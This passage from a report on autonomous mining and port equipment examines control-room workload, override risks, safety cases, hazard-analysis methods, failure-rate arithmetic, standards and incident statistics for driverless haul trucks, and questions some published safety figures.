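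Huawei also names no competing product, port or period for the comparison. Two suppliers with equally good vehicles could count differently. One might count every new path an operator sends to a truck, while the other counts only cases in which the operator steers. The rate does not include a 20-minute wait for the road to clear or a rescue by a mechanic on foot.

The article treats the lower rate as evidence of safer operation, but the rate would fall if the vehicles handled more problems correctly by themselves or if operators missed problems or were too busy to step in. Huawei's figure may be correct under some definition, but it is not evidence that the system needs only a fiftieth as much help as its competitors' systems. A useful test would record every request for help, its cause and duration, the longest queue, and how often someone had to enter the autonomous operating zone.

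### What researchers have found in control rooms

Most of the research relies on site visits, interviews and incident reports. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) draws on visits to ten mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States, and interviews and focus groups with mining staff. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health funded the work. The University of Queensland white paper by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues uses much of the same material, along with incident summaries from Western Australia. For *From truck driver to systems engineer*, Pascoe et al. (2023) interviewed 25 employees face to face at one Western Australian mine, using open and closed questions.

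These sources are less independent than they look. Robin Burgess-Limerick worked on the first two, and both quote Todd Pascoe's doctoral thesis at Curtin University and Chirgwin's study of several control rooms. For example, the controller with 25 trucks who appears in both is the same person at one mine.

Pascoe et al. found that truck driving had fallen drastically and computer work had increased. The work left for people included building virtual models of the mine, calling trucks into loading areas and clearing objects the trucks had detected. Staff also adapted their methods to situations the system's designers had not planned for. These adaptations keep a mine running, but they may never have been tested for safety.

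**Workload.** Several controllers in Chirgwin's study had expected automation to make their work easier, but found it harder. Chirgwin saw some work six hours, and sometimes a whole 12-hour shift, without a break, often because nobody could replace them. They also had to write reports by hand, although the software could record much of the same information. Haight and Burgess-Limerick write that a shortage of controllers leads to overwork and burn-out, which make the shortage worse.

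Radio traffic adds to controllers' workload. Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched a controller receive a second call while still working through the menus to deal with the first, and then have to ask the second caller to repeat the message. People in the pit can't see when a controller is busy, so they may mistake a slow reply for carelessness.

**Alarms.** At the Northparkes mine in Australia, underground loaders drive themselves, but operators supervise them and fill their buckets by remote control. The early system displayed alarms for many faults that mattered only to engineers, and operators had to acknowledge each alarm. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that acknowledging alarms became a habit, which led at least one operator to miss a critical error that could have had serious consequences. The mine then reduced the number of alarms.

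The Northparkes crews could also choose how many loaders each person controlled. One person could manage four, but the crews found this too tiring and settled on three. This evidence is useful because the crews tried both, but the number wouldn't apply to haul trucks, which do not need a remote operator for each load.

More camera views do not necessarily help staff notice a hazard. During the Wilpinjong collision, the trainee's workstation showed the dozer that hit the excavator, but only in small camera views on a side panel. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues consider it understandable that the trainee missed this, since people are very poor at watching for rare events. An automatic alert would have been more useful than another camera.

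**Mode confusion** occurs when a person acts as though a machine were in a different mode. In June 2014, someone calibrating a driverless truck from its cab accidentally switched it to manual. Fifteen seconds later, the truck mounted a windrow. Some remote drill operators use a game controller whose buttons have different functions in its drilling, setup and moving modes. An operator who forgets which mode is active can press a button expecting one function and get another. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues recommend making the current mode obvious, perhaps by sound, so that the operator doesn't need to look for it.

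**Overreliance and loss of skill.** In January 2018, a light vehicle drove through a junction less than 10 metres from a driverless truck that had braked for it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop, which could have been fatal on a slippery road. They infer this trust from a short incident summary that doesn't include the driver's explanation, so the driver may instead have been inattentive.

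Sharon Parker, who studies technology and work at Australia's Future of Work Institute, told Evans that people who monitor AI can become complacent and miss its errors. She also warned that they may lose skills they rarely use, as airline pilots did before rules required regular manual flying. Working in a control room can weaken a person's judgement of the ground as well as their driving skills. Supervisors of underground loaders, for example, can't feel a rough road and may let the loaders travel fast enough to be damaged.

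Some Australian coal mines deal with this by rotating miners between underground work and the control room. *Autonomy for whom?*, a Luleå University of Technology (Sweden) case study of an open-pit mine, found that driverless haulage made work safer and more predictable, but increased the number of procedures and reduced contact between colleagues. The reduced contact is another reason to rotate staff, because controllers who know the road crew are more likely to hear about a soft shoulder before a truck reaches it.

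None of this research shows how much any single change improves safety. The closest to an experiment is a 2014 study of remote dozer operation, which tested combinations of visual, sound and motion cues. Picture quality affected performance most, and motion cues did not improve it. In 2023 Haight and Burgess-Limerick still listed simulator tests of control-room screens as future work. Published trials from 2025 or 2026 that randomly assign controllers to different fleet sizes or alarm designs are hard to find, so mines still choose their staffing largely from experience.

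### The power to override a safety control

Controllers need some power to overrule the software, because its sensors and data can be wrong. Without that power, a truck that stopped for a harmless object might stay there until someone drove out to it. But an override replaces the system's check with a person's, and that person may have less information than the system.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues give the example of trucks that tipped their loads when a signal light was red. When an assignment failed, controllers had to tip the truck remotely, which meant checking the light first. The software could have helped by showing the light's status beside the tipping command, or by blocking the command while the light was red.

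Haight and Burgess-Limerick report a different failure, in which a software error let a controller bypass an interlock and tip a truck at a closed crusher. An interlock blocks an action until conditions are safe. Better training for controllers would not have fixed this fault. Mines have to find such errors by testing software updates, and staff complained that manufacturers told them too little about what had changed.

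The danger has been known for years. A literature review by three Curtin researchers in the World Safety Journal (2022) notes that the Western Australian regulator mentioned remote overriding in a 2014 safety bulletin on driverless machines. A 1989 reference design sponsored by the US Bureau of Mines, and quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, recommends a safety system that stays on in every mode, including when a person has taken full control.

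That principle allows a limited override. A controller who judges a detected object harmless could let one truck pass it at walking pace, while the truck still brakes for anything else. The permission would expire once the truck had passed. For a closed crusher or an area with people inside, the software could block the override until someone at the site confirmed that conditions had changed.

### Why people hesitate to stop production

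Staff may also fail to stop machines when they have the power to. Nobody knows how often this happens, because a missed stop leaves no record and the interviews and site visits described above don't measure it.

Controllers have reasons to hesitate before ordering a stop. In Escondida's driverless zone, a ten-minute stop reduces production by about 2,400 tonnes. The production figures include that loss but not any collision the stop prevented. The controllers Chirgwin interviewed also had to justify their actions in their reports, and a stop that turns out to be unnecessary is harder to justify than an uneventful hour.

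Western Australian incident summaries show that mines stop machines after something has gone wrong. In October 2018, for example, a driverless drill hit a parked light vehicle, and the mine took its other autonomous machines out of service while it tested their hazard detection. Stopping machines on suspicion alone is harder, because the person who stops them may be unable to show that the lost production was justified.

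Recruitment could make controllers more likely to trust the system too much. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a Chilean mine that interviewed more than 200 employees for jobs with its driverless fleet and accepted 80. The mine assessed their interest in the technology, their willingness to retrain and their trust in autonomous systems. Trust probably makes the change to driverless trucks easier, but a mine also needs controllers who doubt the system when something looks wrong. The mine did train its operators to recognise trouble early enough to stop it escalating.

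Smaller stops would reduce the conflict. Stopping one of Escondida's 33 trucks for ten minutes means moving about 74 fewer tonnes, less than half a load for a 200-tonne truck, provided it doesn't block the others. A controller who can stop a single truck or close a single ramp has less reason to wait for certainty than one who can only halt the whole fleet. Managers can also set some rules in advance, such as closing a ramp after any report of a sliding truck, so that the controller doesn't have to weigh lost production against a suspected danger.

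### One operator for several quay cranes

In May 2026, the supplier ABB introduced software for quay cranes at container terminals that automatically picks up and sets down containers over a ship. MarineLink's *ABB Introduces Quay Crane Automation Solution* (2026) reports that operators will be able to supervise several cranes from an office, an arrangement known as crane pooling. The announcement does not give the number of cranes per operator or any safety results.

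Suppose a crane makes 30 lifts an hour and one lift in ten needs two minutes of an operator's help. Each crane then needs six minutes of help an hour, so an operator with four cranes is busy 40 per cent of the time. If swell starts to move the ship and every second lift needs help, each crane needs 30 minutes of help an hour, and the four cranes need two full-time operators.

Pooling operators works well when only one crane has a problem. But cranes working on the same ship share its movement and much of the same wind, so they are likely to need help at the same time. ABB says its system adjusts for both the movement and the wind. If so, demand for operators in bad weather would rise less than in this example, but a terminal should test this in windy weather before deciding how many to employ.

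An operator who switches from one crane to another also needs time to understand the new situation. The second crane may have a container hanging above the deck, and the operator won't yet know how it is swinging or what triggered the request for help. The crane therefore has to hold the load safely until the operator is ready. If it can't, the operator has to be watching before the problem starts, which removes much of the benefit of sharing operators among cranes.

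The operator also needs a source of information besides the software being supervised. ABB's system reads container numbers automatically and confirms where each container goes on the ship. If it misreads a number and the operator's screen shows only the result, the operator will probably approve the mistake. A clear camera picture of the container would let the operator check the number.

An operator who divides their attention equally among four cranes watches each one for 15 minutes an hour, so even a skilled operator can't protect the lashing crews underneath by watching. The crews still need automatic gates and their own means of stopping a crane. The pooled operator can then concentrate on awkward lifts, where there is time to make a decision.

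### How much people should intervene

Some interventions create the danger they are meant to control. The truck that mounted the windrow was in manual mode because someone had made a mistake, and controllers tipped trucks despite red lights. Every vehicle that recovers by itself saves someone a trip into the autonomous operating zone. MarineLink reports that ABB's system reduces the need for manual checks between steps. If operators approve almost everything at those checks, the terminal may lose little by removing them.

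Staff know things that sensors don't detect. A road worker may know that a water cart has just soaked a ramp, and a yard planner may know that a crew is about to start repairs. Pascoe et al. found that staff regularly had to get trucks through situations the designers had not foreseen. If software handles all but the rarest and hardest of these situations, staff will have little practice when one occurs. At seven takeovers a day, for example, Tianjin's remote operators would share two or three in an eight-hour shift, and would need simulator sessions to stay competent.

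The arguments for less intervention mostly concern taking control of individual machines, while the arguments for more concern setting limits, checking plans and correcting the site map. People have time for these tasks and often have information that the software lacks. A site that needs fewer takeovers could therefore keep the same number of controllers and regularly send them out to inspect the roads, instead of assigning each one more trucks.

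## How a system is shown to be safe before and after it starts

Good roads and an accurate site map protect people only if the trucks respond to them as the mine expects. A mine or port gives its reasons for expecting this in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use at a stated site. The site matters because a supplier can test a truck's brakes at its own proving ground but cannot test the mine's ramps, radio coverage or working habits there. Under the Department of Mines and Petroleum's code of practice, builders supply performance specifications, test procedures and details of the remaining risks, which the mine uses in its own risk assessment and safety plan.

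### A safety case for one claim

A full safety case for a hypothetical mine with 100 driverless trucks would contain many claims, including that no driverless truck enters an occupied work area. Each step in the argument for this claim depends on an assumption that could be false.

| Step | What the mine does | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the claim | Counts an area as occupied from when the first person enters until the last one leaves | People enter only after the control room has closed the area, and they stay inside its boundary |
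| 2. Analyse the hazards | Lists the ways a truck could get in, such as a missed closure, an old permission, a slide, an early reopening or an override | The group knows, or can work out, every important way |
| 3. Choose safety functions | (a) Refuses permission for any road that touches a closed area; (b) brakes a truck that nears the boundary without permission; (c) keeps the area closed until each person inside has released it | The site map matches the ground |
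| 4. Set a target | Allows one dangerous failure in ten million truck hours | The failure rates used in the calculation hold in the mine's heat, dust and vibration |
| 5. Test | Tries to make trucks enter, with failed radios, false positions and wet roads | The tests resemble the conditions the trucks will meet |
| 6. Accept the system on site | Surveys the boundaries and repeats the critical tests on its own roads | Nothing important changes afterwards |
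| 7. Monitor | Reviews refused moves, overrides and late stops | The records are complete, and someone acts on them |

A strong result at one step can't make up for a false assumption at another. For example, software that never fails can't protect a crew that enters an area without asking for it to be closed. The hazard analysis is the step most likely to uncover such a false assumption before anyone is hurt.

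### Four ways to look for hazards

Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues, in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, compared four methods of hazard analysis at the University of Queensland. They wanted to know which ones best identify risks that arise between people and automated machines. Two are long-established:

- **HAZID** (hazard identification) is a guided discussion in which a group lists unwanted events, their causes and their consequences.
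- **FMECA** (failure mode, effects and criticality analysis) takes each component or function in turn and asks how it could fail and what would follow.

The other two came later and treat people, software and machines as one system:

- **STPA** (system-theoretic process analysis) starts with a diagram of who or what controls what. The group then asks what would happen if each command were missing, wrong, too early, too late or out of order.
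- **SAfER** (strategies analysis for enhancing resilience) asks what information people need and how they might decide what to do, for example by guessing, copying others or following the procedure. The group then considers whether the design should promote, prevent or tolerate each strategy.

In 2021 the researchers held three one-day workshops, one each on driverless haulage at a surface mine, an automated longwall and a remotely controlled coal preparation plant. A longwall is an underground coal face where a cutting machine works beneath roof supports that move forward by themselves. Each workshop had eight or nine people from the industry, who spent about 75 minutes on each method.

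The methods produced much the same kind of information, but the haulage results show some differences:

| Method | Examples of what the group found | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | A vehicle follows another through the boom gate; a controller overrides a stop because of pressure to do so | Detail on how a series of commands could go wrong |
| FMECA | A worker doesn't lock an area because someone else already has; an escort vehicle turns off its safety bubble too soon | Several functions, including the emergency stop, because time ran out |
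| STPA | An excavator operator marks the next loading place before releasing the truck, which then drives to the new place | All but two of the haulage commands |
| SAfER | Drivers assume that a truck will follow the old wheel tracks; people guess where a safety bubble ends | Three of the seven decision strategies, and any ranking of risks |

The longwall workshop found other problems. The group noted during HAZID that a leaking hose or smoke might go unnoticed for longer with fewer people near the machines. It also identified, using FMECA, the problem of a software update whose new logic the operators don't understand.

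The study can't show how many hazards each method missed, because the researchers had no complete list of hazards to compare the results with. The order of the methods may also have affected the results. Every group began with HAZID and finished with STPA, so participants could reuse ideas from the earlier methods in the later ones, but they may also have been tired by then.

Participants found HAZID familiar and the easiest to learn, though some called it subjective and dependent on past experience, which is scarce for a new system. They had trouble keeping FMECA focused on people because they associated it with equipment. They liked the STPA diagram because drawing it helped the group agree on how the system worked. Some saw SAfER as a useful design tool alongside a risk assessment, but not as a risk assessment itself.

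Their scores after the workshops, out of 5, were close together:

| Method | Ease of learning | Overall effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.63 | 3.70 |
| SAfER | 3.50 | 3.96 |
| STPA | 3.25 | 3.83 |

These scores don't show which method is better. The researchers have no post-workshop survey from the haulage group, so the effectiveness scores come from only about eight or nine people, who each answered three questions. Hassall and colleagues conclude that participants found HAZID the most useful for identifying threats and SAfER the most effective for judging the size of their impact, but the charts for the two workshops suggest the reverse. SAfER averaged about 4.3 on threats and HAZID 4.0, while HAZID averaged 3.9 on the size of the impact and SAfER 3.5.

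The researchers' main conclusion is that no single method is enough, and these small differences don't affect it. They suggest starting with an STPA-style diagram, then using HAZID for an existing system or an STPA-based version of FMECA for a new one, and then using SAfER to examine how people might respond. Nobody tested this combination in the workshops.

Two of the haulage group's findings affect the imaginary mine's safety case. First, a worker may rely on someone else's lock. Safety function (c) is needed because the area could otherwise reopen when that other person leaves. Second, a locked area shows on a vehicle's screen but is invisible to someone on foot, who could easily wander out of it, and this weakens the assumption in step 1. Participants suggested projecting the boundary onto the ground with a laser, or giving people a device that beeps when they reach it.

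### A simple layer that can refuse

The mine's operators can't check every plan the planning engine might produce, because there are too many combinations of trucks, roads and jobs, and a learned dispatcher may produce no explanation of its choices. But the claim requires only that the trucks never carry out a dangerous plan, not that every plan is good. A common design therefore lets the planning engine propose anything and puts a much simpler program, the independent safety layer, between it and the trucks. OpenRing uses the same arrangement to prevent deadlocks, so its guarantee holds for any planner.

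For the claim about work areas, the safety layer could ask three questions about each proposed move:

1. Is the truck's reported position recent and plausible?
2. Does the requested road, plus a margin for error, stay clear of every closed area?
3. Does the truck have the latest list of closed areas?

If any safety check fails, the safety layer blocks the move and the truck stops at the end of the stretch of road already reserved for it. Engineers can test each of these checks thoroughly, which would be impossible for the whole planning engine. The mine can also improve its dispatcher without repeating the whole safety argument, provided the safety layer stays the same.

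The layer still has to act early enough. On the slippery descent in the earlier example, a truck needed 74 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If a controller closes an area that begins 60 metres ahead of that truck, the truck will enter it even if the layer refuses it more road. The layer should therefore show the area as closed only after every truck has left it or stopped before reaching it, and the crew should wait for that confirmation.

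If the planning engine and the safety layer use the same satellite receiver, one false position can mislead both. To be independent, the safety layer needs a second source of position and its own way to apply the brakes. People other than the planning engine's developers should check the layer, since developers may repeat their own misunderstandings in the tests.

Even a well-built layer cannot protect against a wrong site map. It would have allowed the turn in WorkSafe WA's report 226, for example, because the route was valid on the map. Only checking the map against the ground can find this kind of error.

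The layer also cannot block something that nobody has specified as dangerous. Hassall and colleagues mention a truck that hits a spilled rock and turns it into a projectile. If the rock injures someone inside a closed area, the claim that no truck entered the area is still true. The mine would need a separate claim about spillage, and probably a wider margin around the crew.

Wrongly refusing permissions also causes problems. With a 24-minute cycle, the 100 trucks make 250 trips an hour. If each trip needs ten permissions and the layer wrongly refuses one in 1,000, it stops a truck two or three times an hour. Controllers would soon get used to overriding it, so the mine should investigate these false refusals as well as cases where the layer should have refused permission but didn't.

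### How rare a dangerous failure has to be

A safety function can fail harmlessly, by stopping a truck for no reason, or dangerously, by letting it continue. The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the first three safety integrity levels (SILs) are:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected failures a year over 600,000 hours |
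|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 to 6 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0.06 to 0.6 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.006 to 0.06 |

SIL 4 is stricter still and rare in machinery. The last column applies to the imaginary mine, where 100 trucks each run 6,000 hours a year, for a total of 600,000 hours. At one dangerous failure per million hours, the mine would average 0.6 a year, or about one every 20 months. Any given year would have a 55 per cent chance of having none.

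The mine's target of one failure in ten million hours, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, means it would expect a failure about once in 17 years. A failure lets a truck into an occupied area only if the truck is heading for one before anybody discovers the fault. If this happens in one failure out of ten, the mine would expect a truck to enter an occupied area about once in 170 years. Whether this is rare enough is a judgement, and the mine would have to justify its assumption of one in ten.

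Running the trucks and waiting for incidents can't show that the system meets this target. If dangerous failures occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below λ, the mine needs enough incident-free hours to make that chance no more than 5 per cent:

T = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one failure in ten million hours, T is about 30 million hours, or 50 years for this fleet. If one failure occurs during that time, T rises to about 47 million hours, or 79 years, and the mine would have replaced the trucks several times by then.

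After one incident-free year, the mine could claim only that the rate of dangerous failures is below five per million hours, which is 50 times its target. Even this claim assumes that every dangerous failure causes an incident, but a broken brake valve may go unnoticed for months if no truck needs to stop at a boundary.

Engineers therefore estimate the system's dangerous failure rate by adding up the rates of its parts. Suppose that, after allowing for faults the system detects and handles safely, the position receiver contributes 0.3 dangerous failures per ten million hours, the controller 0.2 and the brake valve 0.4. The total is 0.9, just within the target.

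A second, separate channel can reduce the rate, but only if the two don't fail for the same reason. Suppose each channel has one hidden dangerous failure per million hours, and staff test both every 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels will be out of action together about once in a billion hours. If 5 per cent of the failures have a shared cause, such as the same faulty update, this will happen about once in 20 million hours, or 50 times as often. Making the two channels different is therefore usually more useful than adding a third.

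This arithmetic works for parts that wear out or break at random, but software does neither. If software mishandles a particular combination of inputs, it will do so every time they occur, and component failure data can't predict how often that will be. IEC 61508 therefore calls for stricter methods of design, review and testing at higher levels. Following these methods is evidence that the developers were careful, but it doesn't measure how often the software will fail.

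### What tests and simulations can show

Tests can trigger a safety function far more often than ordinary driving does. If a mine sends trucks towards a closed area 300 times and the safety layer stops them every time, the mine can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such attempts would end with a truck entering the area. But this holds only for attempts like those in the test. Three hundred runs on a dry road at noon are weak evidence of how the safety layer would perform in a storm at night, so it is better to include varied conditions in the tests, such as failed radios, drifting position estimates and areas that close just as a truck approaches.

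Simulation allows many more runs, including ones too dangerous to try with a real truck. But an error in the simulator affects every run, so adding more runs doesn't reveal it. Suppose the simulator assumes a grip of 0.5 on the 10 per cent descent, where the actual grip after rain is 0.2. The simulated truck stops from 40 km/h in 27 metres and passes every test in which the closed area begins 30 metres ahead. The real truck needs 74 metres and would stop 44 metres inside the closed area.

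The mine can look for such errors in the simulator by repeating some of the simulated manoeuvres on its own roads, with an empty truck and a loaded one. If the measured stopping distances differ from the simulated ones, engineers have to correct the simulator before relying on its results. The simulator's road layout should also come from an independent survey. If the simulator loads the same site map as the traffic controller, both will contain the same map errors, and the simulation won't reveal them.

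Simulation is most useful for finding failures, since engineers can confirm each one on a real truck. Showing that no failures remain is much harder, because the simulator must accurately model everything that could cause one.

Before mines accept a system, the Department of Mines and Petroleum expects them to document the test procedures and results, and to have a formal process for unresolved defects. Mines should be able to trace each test to the version of the system they tested. The department's code also suggests starting with a small, simple operation and building up capacity gradually, which limits the harm if an assumption is wrong.

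### Learned components

Engineers can read a conventional rule such as "brake for any object within 20 metres" and work out when it applies, but they can't do this with a neural network that recognises people in camera pictures, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training. Nobody can list in advance all the pictures it will get wrong.

How much this matters depends on where the network is in the system. A learned dispatcher behind an independent safety layer may choose badly and waste fuel, but the safety layer doesn't rely on the dispatcher's choices. A learned detector that decides whether to brake is part of the safety function, so its mistakes count directly against the target.

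If the detector finds the person in all of 3,000 separate test encounters, the mine can be 95 per cent confident that the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000. At a site with ten encounters a day, that could still mean one missed person every 100 days. The encounters also have to be separate, because 3,000 frames from a video of one worker in a bright jacket are closer to a single test.

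One way to limit the risk is to let the detector make a truck more cautious but never less cautious. It can stop a truck when it recognises a person, but it cannot cancel a stop triggered by a laser scanner. The safety case then rests on the laser scanner and other conventional controls. However, the truck still stops for harmless objects, and avoiding those stops is often the reason for installing a learned detector.

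### What the technical standards cover

No single standard covers the whole safety case. The most specific one for mines is ISO 17757, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), which sets safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous machines, including their hardware, software and infrastructure. It covers surface and underground mining but not remote control, which another standard covers. ISO published the current edition, the second, in July 2019 and reviewed and confirmed it in 2024. The UK edition, the British Standards Institution's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), refers to IEC 61508 and to two machinery standards on the safety of control systems, ISO 13849 and ISO 19014.

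IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010, applies to electrical and electronic safety functions in any industry. It covers them from hazard analysis to retirement. It gives a method for setting and meeting safety targets, but doesn't list the hazards of a haul truck or a container crane.

The closest standard for ports is ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023) gives automated guided vehicles as an example, and an annex specifies how to prepare the area where the trucks work. But the standard has no requirements for towed trailers, which many driverless terminal trucks pull. It also doesn't cover the extra hazards of public roads, extreme climates or dangerous loads such as acids, which some containers hold.

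The 2023 edition is still current, but ISO is revising it. A draft of the next edition, *Industrial trucks* (ISO, 2026), was open for public comment in Germany until 9 September 2026. Its scope defines the trucks as powered machines with at least three wheels that operate in an industrial environment, though the wording could change before publication.

Standards for AI in safety functions are less advanced. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), numbered TR 5469, is a technical report, which provides information but doesn't set requirements. A planned technical specification, TS 22440, is meant to set them. The project to write TS 22440 as a single document, also titled *Artificial intelligence*, ended on 6 May 2024, and the work now continues in separate parts.

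Part 1 contains the requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's listing for it, this part covers three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a camera system that decides when to brake.
- A conventional safety function that protects people from a system that uses AI, such as the independent safety layer.
- AI as a tool for designing or checking safety functions, such as a language model that writes rules for the layer.

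Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to its listing, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, so the set was unfinished at that date. A site that wants to use a learned detector in a safety function therefore has to develop much of the safety argument itself.

### Testing again after a change

A safety case describes the system as it was when tested, but mines constantly change their roads and suppliers keep updating their software. The Department of Mines and Petroleum asks for tests after system changes, and for calibration and testing after repairs, scheduled maintenance, component upgrades and a machine's return to driverless work.

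Repeating every test after every change would stop the mine. The safety case helps here, because it shows which assumptions a change could affect:

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New dispatcher, same safety layer | The layer can keep up with the number and type of requests | Connections between the two programs, heavy traffic, refusal rate |
| New version of the safety layer | Every earlier result for safety functions (a) to (c) | All tests of those functions, first in simulation and then on a truck |
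| New or steeper road | Stopping distance, radio coverage, match between map and ground | Survey, signal check, braking on the steepest stretch |
| More trucks | Radio messages arrive on time | Response times with the full fleet |
| Retrained detector | It still recognises everyone the old version did | The full set of encounters, including past misses |

The mine can save time by testing at the limits of what it expects to build. If it has tested loaded trucks on a wet 10 per cent descent, a gentler road with a similar surface needs only a survey, a signal check and correct markings. A 12 per cent descent is outside those limits. With a grip of 0.2, a truck travelling at 40 km/h would need 90 metres to stop there, compared with 74 metres on the 10 per cent descent, so the mine would have to lower the speed limit or reserve more road.

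A retrained detector needs broader tests than its developers might expect, because training can change how it responds to any picture. For example, extra night pictures could improve it at night and make it worse in fog. The mine therefore shouldn't let the detector keep learning while the trucks are working. Each new version should stay fixed and go through the full set of tests before it controls a brake.

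Updates also weaken the evidence from operating experience. If the safety software changes twice a year, each version runs for about 300,000 hours. Even with no failures, that is only enough to show that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 hours, and the mine's target rate is a hundred times lower. Hours from earlier versions count only if engineers can show that the change didn't affect the safety function, which is easier when the safety layer is small and separate.

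Some changes happen too gradually to prompt a new test. The NSW Resources Regulator warns that mines may be tempted to use autonomous machines more widely without reassessing the risks, much as Wilpinjong did when it went from one semi-autonomous dozer to four. The regulator also wants mines to check their critical controls as part of routine maintenance and inspection. For safety function (b), this could mean sending an empty truck towards a closed but unoccupied area every month and measuring its stopping distance. If that distance grows from month to month, the mine has a chance to find worn brakes or a slippery road before a truck reaches the boundary.

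## What the incident figures show

Two figures from one study of BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia give very different impressions of how much driverless haul trucks improve safety. One is an incident rate about 11 per cent lower than with drivers, and the other is a fall of more than 90 per cent over four years.

Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, analysed 998 haul-truck incidents at one mine as it replaced its drivers, covering the financial years 2014 to 2018. Driven trucks had 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks had 866, or 11 per cent fewer. The paper does not name the mine, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify it as Jimblebar. Their report and the one by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues both cite the paper for the 90 per cent fall, but their passages on Jimblebar leave out the 11 per cent difference.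 Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), appears to come from the same research, so the four documents amount to one source.

### What counted as an incident

The researchers searched the mine's safety database for reports with health, safety, environmental or financial consequences, then read 1,223 of them to find those involving a truck. An incident was therefore any truck event that someone at the mine had recorded, whether an injury, a dented tray or a sudden stop for an obstacle. The water cart collision in WorkSafe WA's report 226, which Haight and Burgess-Limerick place at Jimblebar, would count as one incident, and so would a truck drifting out of its lane on an empty road.

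The researchers' initial search for health and safety incidents missed some they already knew about, because the mine had filed many driverless-truck incidents as financial. With nobody in the cab, damage to a truck can be treated as just a repair cost. A company that counted only its "safety" reports would get a lower incident rate for driverless trucks than this study did.

The totals also hide large differences between types of incident. The study recorded 566 incidents with driven trucks and 432 with driverless ones, which at the published rates means about 585,000 and 499,000 hours of work. Dividing the counts for each type by those hours gives:

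| Incidents per million hours | Driven | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 968 | 866 |
| Injury to a driver or technician | 233 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 231 | 66 |
| Slide or lane breach | 34 | 381 |

Injuries almost disappeared, mainly because nobody was sitting in the cab. Drivers had hurt their backs, necks and shoulders on rough roads and when excavators dropped heavy loads into the tray. The three injuries with driverless trucks happened during refuelling, testing and fault-finding.

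Lane breaches were more common with driverless trucks. These trucks braked hard when they lost the network or detected an object, and on a wet road they could slide. In the early days, a truck that reached a 20 km/h zone braked immediately from 60 km/h. But part of the increase may come from better detection. A driverless truck's software can detect whenever the truck leaves its lane, while a driver who slides over the line and recovers may never report it. If so, the study counts breaches by driverless trucks more fully than breaches by driven ones, and the true difference in favour of driverless trucks is larger than 11 per cent.

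The difference could also be due to chance. If incidents happen independently, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 21 per cent fewer incidents with driverless trucks to 1 per cent more.

For driven trucks, the most common hazard was the driver's awareness, a factor in 140 incidents, or about 25 per cent. For driverless trucks it was road conditions, a factor in 116 incidents, or about 27 per cent. Removing the driver necessarily removed the first hazard, but incidents involving road conditions also became more frequent, rising from about 55 per million hours with driven trucks to about 233 with driverless ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick write that nobody knows whether driverless trucks lose traction more often than driven ones. The Jimblebar counts suggest that they did at that mine, at least during the changeover, though stricter detection may also explain some of this increase.

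### The fall of more than 90 per cent

The 11 per cent figure compares two kinds of truck over the whole period. The 90 per cent figure compares the first year with the last, for all the mine's trucks together:

| Financial year | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million hours | 589 | 858 | 724 | 540 | 51 |

Both figures could be right. If better roads and procedures made both kinds of truck safer every year, the mine's total could fall steeply while the gap between the two kinds stayed small, and the fall would be weak evidence about the effect of automation.

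Nearly all of the fall came in the final year. The rate fell by 8 per cent between 2014 and 2017, then by nine tenths over the next 12 months. Pascoe and colleagues credit longer operating hours and the removal of drivers from hazards, but neither explains why the drop was so sudden. A change in what staff recorded could produce the same pattern, as could ending the count before the year was over.

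The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives an average of 921 incidents per million hours for all trucks over the period, but an average cannot exceed the highest annual rate, which is 858. The two calculations must have used different hours or different sets of incidents, and the paper does not explain the difference. Until someone reconciles them, neither the 11 per cent nor the 90 per cent reliably measures what automation achieved. The drop in injuries is more convincing, because the hours would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly 40 to cancel it out.

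### Later figures from BHP and Rio Tinto

BHP has since published more favourable comparisons. In a 2022 speech that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote, the company reported 75 per cent fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines without driverless trucks. It also said that events with fatal potential fell by 65 per cent across its Western Australian iron ore division between 2018 and 2022, and attributed this partly to automation. BHP also mentioned an anti-collision programme for mobile equipment, so driverless trucks may account for only some of the improvement.

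AMSJ's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to 'eliminate' fatalities* quotes Laura Tyler, then BHP's chief technical officer, on a 90 per cent reduction in potentially fatal near misses between vehicles at Jimblebar and Newman. This narrower figure does not confirm the fall at Jimblebar, because the study counted everything down to a damaged fuel hose. Outsiders cannot check BHP's percentages without the counts and hours behind them.

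Haight and Burgess-Limerick report rates from Rio Tinto of about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its other sites. They caution that most of the driverless sites are in Australia, so the tenfold difference could partly reflect other differences between countries.

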